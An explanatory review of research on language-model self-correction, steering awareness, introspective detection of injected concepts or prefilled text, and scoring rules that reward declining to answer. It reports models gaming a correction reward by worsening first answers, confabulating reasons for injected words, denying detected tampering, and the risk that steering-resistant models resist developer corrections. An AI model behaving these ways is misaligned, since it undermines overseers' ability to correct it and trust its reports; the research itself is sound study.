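Training a model to detect steering, in which someone alters its activations, doesn't necessarily make it resist the steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect steering and identify the concept used. The best model detected 95.5% of cases, with no false alarms on unaltered inputs. But when the researchers steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five gave the wrong answer more often than before training. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the rate rose from 21.2% to 34.8%.

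Some of that increase is misleading. Under the strongest steering, 55% of the untrained Qwen model's replies were too incoherent to state the wrong answer clearly, while the trained model stayed fluent and stated it. But the training also did real damage. Without any steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Gemma 2 9B's score on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

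These models had learned to report steering, but their training hadn't rewarded them for answering correctly while being steered. As this reference uses the term, a system that reports a problem and then acts as before hasn't noticed it. Whether resistance to steering is desirable depends on who is steering. Developers also use steering to make models more honest or less flattering, and a model that resists interference in general could resist those changes.

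### Why imitating corrections had failed before

Google DeepMind had met a similar difficulty two years earlier, in a model solving maths problems without steering. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve a problem, told it the solution might contain an error, and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The instruction was the same whether the solution was right or wrong. Before training, this review lowered the model's accuracy because the model spoiled far more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

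The table shows what happened after several kinds of training. The last two columns are shares of all 500 test problems.

| Training | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
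| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe (reinforcement learning) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training only on successful corrections gives a model no examples of right answers it should leave alone, and the model trained this way changed even more right answers to wrong ones. Adding such examples solved that problem, but the model then rarely changed any answer. In the fifth row, it made no corrections and introduced no errors. A plausibility check that behaved this way would raise no false alarms but would miss every absurd output.

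Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The first is distribution shift, where the mistakes in the training data differ from the mistakes the model makes later. As training progressed, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is behaviour collapse, where the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with little or no change.

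Distribution shift could also have affected the training by McKenzie and colleagues, since Claude wrote the off-topic passages and the 8B model never practised on its own steered text. But this doesn't fit the result very well, because the model restarted more often, when a failure to recognise its own drifting should have made it restart rarely.

### How SCoRe rewards a correction

SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' method, avoids distribution shift by training the model on attempts it has just written. A program scores both the first answer and the revision against the known solution, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these scores still led to collapse, because a model that always gets the training problems right on the first attempt scores as high as one that corrects itself.

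The training therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore keeps making its usual mistakes, which gives it something to correct, and it can't succeed just by improving its first attempt. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus for improving on the first. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second attempts, the second attempt's reward is r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁).

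| First answer, then second | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 11 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −10 |

Whether the first answer was right or wrong, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one. Without the bonus, it would earn only 1 more. The bonus therefore makes the second answer count for much more than the first, and it penalizes spoiling a right answer as heavily as it rewards correcting a wrong one.

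SCoRe gives 11 in total for an error followed by a correction and only 2 for two right answers. It avoids encouraging deliberate mistakes by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer gets no credit for the later bonus. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports that a model trained with a related method exploited such a reward by making its first answers worse.

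### What SCoRe achieved

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on the maths problems. Reviewing its answers had previously lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and now raised it by 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement (14.4 points) came about because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It corrected only 29 wrong answers across 500 problems, up from 23, and still left about 85% of its wrong answers uncorrected.

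Much of the final accuracy also came from better first attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% without any review, 2.6 points below SCoRe's 64.4%. Removing either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from reviewing.

The results on programming were stronger. The share of programs that worked rose from 52.4% to 64.6% after review, and the model corrected a faulty program on 15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9% before training. It had trained on different programming tasks, so the skill carried over to new problems. Reviewing also combined well with voting. When the model was allowed 32 maths solutions per problem, writing 16, reviewing each one and voting among the results raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for voting among 32 separate solutions.

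### Errors that a model would correct in someone else's work

Later work suggests that models can often correct an error but don't do so when it is in their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when it appeared as the user's answer but not when it appeared as the model's own.

Tsui measures this blind spot as 1 − a/b, where a is the model's final-answer accuracy when the error is in its own reply and b is its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. A model that scores 28% and 80% has a blind spot of 65%, close to the average of 64.5% for the 14 models tested, none of which had the extensive reasoning training that is now common. This may help explain why Llama-3.3-70B continued so many off-topic texts in its own turn.

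The training data are a likely cause. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in collections of fine-tuning examples. In the ordinary collections, the typical example had none. In two of the three collections written by reasoning models, the typical example had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76.0%.

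Tsui's result is more encouraging for imitation than McKenzie and colleagues' because Tsui measured whether the models reached the right answer. One difference is that nothing kept pushing Tsui's models towards the error after they had identified it.

But planted errors make the problem look easier than it is. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. All three main test sets also contain only errors, so they can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Theron's experiment suggests this could happen often, since doubt also led the models in it to abandon correct work.

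Backtracking, or visibly going back to reconsider an answer, may help little even in models that do it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when steering was used to suppress backtracking, the models recovered from wrong answers slightly less often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Newer ways to train self-correction

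Reinforcement learning has remained the main approach. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits reinforcement learning, rather than imitation, with making self-correction usable, and cites S²R, a method that trains a model to check and then revise its work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) provides some support for this. All the models in that study corrected some errors planted in their reasoning, but only R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, avoided a substantial loss of accuracy.

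Other researchers have changed what the model practises on. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model on preferences between individual steps before teaching it to correct itself. This gave more robust results than starting with imitation. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses two-stage reinforcement learning to train a model that looks at a picture of a chart and writes the code to produce it. In the first stage, the model writes several revisions of the same first attempt, so only the revisions can cause differences in reward. In the second, it practises writing both the first attempt and the revision. The model's first attempts also improved.

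Abbasloo and Cheng studied a case that SCoRe doesn't cover, where someone argues that the model's answer is wrong. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with SCoRe and with their own method, Self-Disagreement. In Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its answer, judges whether the alternative answer is right, and then answers again. Training rewards correct answers and a correct judgment, and it penalizes giving up a correct answer and rejecting a valid challenge equally.

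They then showed each model 327 questions, with an answer already given and challenges from 17 sources. The table covers cases where either the answer or the challenge was right, but not both.

| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a valid challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% |
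| Gemma-2 9B, no extra training | 24.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% |

SCoRe improved the models' first answers but barely helped them tell good challenges from bad ones. This run used only 250 training steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with 3,000 in the original, and SCoRe's training never included opposing arguments.

Self-Disagreement made both models far better at defending right answers, but they also rejected around 40% of valid challenges. For Qwen, much of the change was a general shift towards keeping its first answer, since the average of its rates for defending right answers and accepting valid challenges rose only from 68.7% to 73.8%. Gemma's average rose from 59.0% to 76.2%, a clearer improvement in distinguishing valid challenges from invalid ones. Telling the untrained models to keep their first answer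 had much less effect.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model's challengers are wrong. On these figures, the trained Qwen model makes more right decisions than the untrained one if over 42% of challenges are wrong. For Gemma, the threshold is 32%. The training would probably have helped Claudius, the shop agent, when customers argued for discounts, but it might have made Claudius even less likely to listen to the customer who pointed out that the Coke Zero next door was free.

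## Whether a model can tell that it did not mean to say a word

McKenzie and colleagues inserted off-topic text into Llama-3.3-70B's own turn, and the model sometimes disowned it. It could have done so just by reading the text. A person who blurts out the wrong word can also notice the mistake by remembering what they were about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can do something similar. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the newest model in it is Claude Opus 4.1.

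Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change. While the model read the sentence, before "bread" appeared, Lindsey used activation steering to add the concept of bread to its activations. The model now said it had meant the word and made up a reason for thinking of it. The reason was so strained that the model backed away from it, but in another example it defended its explanation confidently.

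Lindsey found the direction for bread by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for similar requests about other words. Because the model was about to discuss bread, the direction may represent an intention to talk about bread as well as the concept of bread.

### Why the text alone does not explain the answer

The written conversation is the same in both versions, so the added concept must have changed the model's answer. Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with controls. Adding the matching concept reduced the share of prefills that the model called accidents by more than adding an unrelated concept did, so the effect depends on which concept is added. Adding the matching concept later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect.

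The model's judgment about whether it meant to say the word therefore depends partly on its activations before the word appeared, where an intention would be. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and smaller in many of the other models. In Opus 4.1, it was strongest when Lindsey altered a layer slightly more than halfway through the model.

But the added concept could have made the model misread the sentence as being about bread, which would make "bread" a natural reply. To check for this, Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy the sentence exactly. Accurate copying rules out the simplest kind of misreading, but the model could still have connected the sentence with bread.

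Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food, write about it, and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Suppose it wrote about apples and correctly reported no prefill. If the researchers then replaced its stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, leaving the answer about apples unchanged, the model falsely reported a prefill. They could produce this error in all eight subject areas they tried, although the best moment for the swap varied.

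The reverse swap made the model less likely to report real prefills. When the answer began with prefilled words about haggis, swapping in activations from the haggis request made the model treat those words as its own. Across five subject areas, the model's probability of reporting a prefill fell from between 56% and 99% to 16% in one area and below 1% in the other four.

This is good evidence that the model compares its answer with something stored earlier, but the stored activations also represent the user's request. After the first swap, the model may simply have detected that an essay about apples doesn't answer a request about haggis. Comparing the answer with the request would be more useful for catching absurd outputs than comparing it with an intention, because it could also flag an answer the model meant to give.

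The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to make this comparison when someone asks for it. An agent that places orders would need software to prompt it to make the comparison after each order.

### Slips and bad decisions

A comparison with an earlier intention can catch a word that the model didn't mean to write, but it doesn't test whether the intention was sensible:

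| | The model meant it | The model did not mean it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensible** | Passes: a normal order for milk | False alarm: someone corrects a price in the model's draft |
| **Absurd** | Miss: a Cybertruck for $1 | Caught: "bread" in reply to an unrelated sentence |

Most of the absurd outputs in the earlier sections are like the Cybertruck example, in that the model meant to write them. An agent that reasons its way to a bad price intends to write that price, so the comparison shows no mismatch. The same is true of the advice to walk to the car wash and the $32,000 total calculated from half a table. Asking the agent whether it meant the price could make matters worse, because it might invent a justification, as the Claude model did for "bread".

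Matt Smith's agent put 72 eggs in his shopping cart and could find no reason for them, so this may have been closer to a slip. But making the comparison requires the earlier conversation, which may no longer fit in the model's context window.

### Noticing an injected concept

In a companion experiment, Lindsey asked models directly about their activations. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the injected word, and then identified the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already written the word might have worked out the concept by reading its own reply.

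At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

In many of the failures, the concept affected the answer, but the model did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With stronger injections, the concept dominated the reply. Some models noticed only after writing the word, which resembles the mid-answer recoveries in Llama-3.3-70B.

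The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. A model is unlikely to have such an explanation when it makes a real mistake.

The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, if tampering were rare, most of the model's reports would be false alarms, as in the search for dangerous drug orders.

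### Detecting that something is wrong without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two large models with downloadable weights. Both models could often detect that a concept had been injected without being able to name it. Their most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

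The models' wrong guesses weren't related to the injected concept, as they should have been if the models had partial knowledge of it. Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before Qwen3-235B began its reply. The model detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. This suggests that a model often names the concept because the continuing injection pushes it to use that word, not because it has recognised the concept.

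A plausibility check can stop an order without identifying the problem. But a person then has to find out what is wrong, and an alarm with no explanation is easier to dismiss.

The injections also made Qwen3-235B answer yes to questions when the correct answer was no. At one of the best settings, in 29% of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands. It answered yes to an absurd question about someone injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3% of coherent replies. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these false answers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

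In a smaller model, this tendency to say yes explains the whole effect. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B appeared to detect strong early-layer injections with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections increased its inclination to say that humans can breathe underwater without equipment by just as much.

A general tendency to say yes can't help a model choose between numbered sentences, so Hahami and colleagues also asked the model which of ten sentences had received an injection. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the injection was in later layers. Even this small model had usable information about the change, although its yes-or-no answers didn't show it.

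### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may also detect an injection internally and still answer that there was none. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked about it. They converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

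Without an explanation, the injection barely changed the model's final answer. The difference became much larger when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations:

| Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 trials |
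| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 trials |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no explanation | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The figure for Opus 4.1 counts only answers that also named the concept, Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies, and the last two rows give the probability of "yes".

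The document doesn't help every model, and it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that wrongly telling Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that someone had changed its weights (the numbers set in training) worked about as well as correctly telling it that someone had changed its activations. The model could detect a change but apparently couldn't tell what kind it was.

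The model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, which seems to contradict Lederman and Mahowald. With the most helpful prompt, it almost always identified "programming" but never "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may just have made the right word more likely, without the model recognising it as injected.

A signal that never reaches the answer could still be useful to a developer with access to the activations, since software could read it directly. But the signals in these experiments came from injected concepts, and the experiments did not test whether a similar signal appears when a model orders eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

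### Is this introspection or a general alarm?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials of Lindsey's test, so a correct answer can't show which of these the model detected. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its activations.

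Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The researchers then asked the models to choose whether their prompt had been manipulated, their activations had been altered, or neither. Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. They say this test doesn't show that models can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't.

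Researchers also want evidence that a model represents facts about its own activations and does not merely react to them. A simple program that reported tampering whenever the activations grew unusually large could pass many detection tests, but few people would call that introspection.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an internal anomaly does count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. In their test, the model saw ten labelled words and had to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They scored only the first word of the reply, so the model couldn't get clues from its own answer.

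| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

A random guess at the position would be right 10% of the time. The researchers had kept the concepts that each model located best, so the rates for arbitrary concepts would probably be lower. The models also gave many more false alarms than in the yes-or-no tests, and Llama named a position in more than a third of the trials where nothing had changed.

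Zou and colleagues traced these answers to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. One group of heads affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even when the later heads still carried the position. This could be how a model denies a change that is detectable in its activations.

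The arrangement is more elaborate than a simple threshold, but that doesn't establish whether the model represents facts about its own state. A developer who wants to catch absurd outputs may not need to know, since an alarm for anything irregular could be useful whatever its mechanism. The bigger problem is that the alarm, like other anomaly detectors, might flag correct but surprising answers and miss absurd ones that are not unusual for the model.

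### What post-training adds

Post-training seems to create much of this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that before post-training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it no longer raised false alarms.

Checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, show that fine-tuning on good replies was not enough for it to distinguish real injections from normal trials. It could do so after preference training, which uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

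A follow-up experiment compared the two methods more directly, starting from the fine-tuned model. After preference training on pairs of better and worse replies, the model reported an injection 14.4 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't. After training on only the better replies from such pairs, it reported an injection 13.5 points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The contrast between good and bad replies therefore seems to matter, even though the pairs were ordinary preference data, not examples of detecting injections.

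Post-training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse. Training a small set of added parameters raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false alarms, so developers could probably improve this ability considerably by training for it.

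Asvin G. and Lindsey found a related change in post-trained models, whose next-word entropy is three to four times lower on text they wrote themselves than on other text. Low entropy means the model is nearly certain what comes next.

Part of that gap could come from comparing different kinds of text, so the researchers also had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was most certain when reading its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. OLMo-3 32B did not show it before post-training. It appeared after fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and preference training extended it to text presented in other ways.

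One likely reason is that a model rarely assigns low probability to its own words. Adding an unexpected word to a passage tends to make the model less certain about the next one, so a rise in entropy could signal inserted text. It would be a poor signal of the model's own absurd answers, which mostly consist of words the model rated as likely. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use its internal measure of surprise when asked whether its answer was prefilled. A model can therefore react to unfamiliar text without being able to report it, or report it without reacting to it.

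### Noticing inserted text and acting on it

A single word like "bread" is an easy case because it has nothing to do with the sentence. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests more natural insertions. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues first found questions on which a model consistently preferred one of two options, then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's turn.

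When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on the test, and raised no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual preference without saying anything was wrong. That still counts as noticing if the mismatch caused the change.

An unfamiliar writing style mainly affects whether a model says that the text isn't its own, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affects whether it goes back to its usual answer. A model can judge style from the text alone, so many of these detections may not involve any memory of an earlier intention. Style also doesn't help a model detect its own absurd outputs, because they are in its usual style.

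Conflict with a preference is a more promising cue because it concerns what the text says. It could help with an absurd order that the model would normally reject and went along with only in this conversation, but not with a mistake the model makes every time.

Wang and colleagues also gave models longer records of agents' work, including attempts to fix software. The models sometimes disowned earlier steps, but this depended strongly on the set of tasks, whether the work had succeeded, and hidden details of formatting. An agent that rejects earlier work because of its formatting could throw away a correct result and keep a faulty one.

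## Rewarding a model for declining to answer

Even a model that can detect a problem needs an incentive to act on it. Most tests of language models provide no incentive to decline, because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. When they asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, all three answered incorrectly instead of declining. One described a statistical term, another an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

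### Where the guesses come from

Pretraining leads to some false answers even if the training text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that the share of such facts a pretrained model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

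Any language model can be used to judge statements by accepting those it gives a high enough probability and rejecting the rest. In a related proof, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging in this way, provided that its probabilities fit the training text well, as pretraining encourages.

A model can avoid errors of this kind by declining to answer. The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. But developers compare models mainly by accuracy. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for declining, and the tenth may score it below an answer that contains factual errors.

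Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, the factual test that Oumi used to check Google's answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions if each error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors as the other model. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

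### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. Answering therefore scores better than declining, on average, only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, the examiner uses L = t/(1 − t).

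| Confidence needed (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected points at 60% confidence | Expected points at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The first version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a wrong answer at the 75% threshold as 2. With that penalty, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

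This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Some school exams have also long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, and that developers should add penalties to the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests for false answers, which rarely make it onto leaderboards.

When the instructions state the penalty for wrong answers, a careful model can guess if there is no penalty. Told that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini declined to answer just 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

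### Which scoring rule favours a careful model

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers a question twice and declines if it judges that the two answers disagree. They ran four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA with and without this safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score when told that errors cost 1, without and with the check |
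|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 and 0.61 | 0.46 and 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 and 0.42 | 0.18 and 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 and 0.36 | 0.22 and 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 and 0.34 | 0.14 and 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judges models by accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the check raised every model's score, even when the questions didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to give the developer a reason to include the check. Stating the penalty also helped models without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

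However, the models adjusted too little. Although every question stated the terms, all four models scored below zero without the check at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The experiment compares ways of using finished models. Nobody trained a model under the new scoring, so the claim that better tests would produce more careful models remains a prediction, though a reasonable one. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) adds that they blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives without measuring how much each contributes.

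### Can a model tell when to decline?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that rewarding abstention can't solve the problem because a language model has no internal way to detect when it lacks support for an answer. On this view, a model can only learn which kinds of question usually precede the words "I don't know".

Later work on models' activations provides evidence against the strong form of this claim. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of a refusal, such as "Don't know". Which score was higher matched whether the model then answered or declined 97.6% of the time.

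When one answerable question was compared with one unanswerable question, this difference leaned further towards answering for the answerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore had useful information about whether they could answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the components that control whether a model answers or declines, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each one. They trained the dials to favour answers to answerable questions and refusals of unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed every dial first towards fully on and then towards fully off. Most dials followed the second pressure. The components whose dials resisted it, typically about 5%, make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit.

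In all ten models, the components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour declining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Strengthening the later components made the models answer about a third fewer unanswerable questions, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to about 42%. This suggests that the change mostly made the models more likely to decline questions in general.

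Reading the components worked better than strengthening them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network on the circuit's activity to decide whether the model should answer. Correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and needless refusals fell from 32% to 12.7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the figures suggest, the network still let the model answer about a quarter of the unanswerable ones. Semantic entropy did little better than guessing on the same questions.

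The study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so it doesn't show that a model can detect when it is about to get an answerable question wrong. The small network also needed labelled examples, so the models contained the signal but had not learned to use it fully. Several training methods are designed to teach them to do so.

### Fine-tuning on "I am unsure"

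An early method, R-Tuning, uses ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once.
2. Software compares the answers with the answer key and sorts the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
3. Each training example consists of a question, the correct answer, a further question asking whether the model is sure, and the reply "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on how the model did.
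4. The model learns to produce both the answer and the statement about how sure it is.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On a broad set of exam questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects left out of the training, it scored 77.4, compared with 67.4. But on unfamiliar subjects in a different set of factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

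One variant sorts questions without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most disagreement among their answers get the label "unsure". This generally gave better rankings than the original method. But if the model gave the same absurd answer all ten times, the question would get the label "sure".

Both versions also use labels that describe the model before fine-tuning. As training changes what the model can answer, some of those labels go out of date. Reinforcement learning avoids this by grading the model's current answers.

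### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLCR, a method in which the model also states its confidence, q. RLCR subtracts the squared difference between q and the 1 or 0, so the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

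| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns an average reward of 0.20, while claiming 60% earns 0.36. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

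This second property matters because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, the same response gets no reward.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They deleted some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had too little information. The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

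| Training | Accuracy on this task | Gap on this task | Gap on six other sets of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
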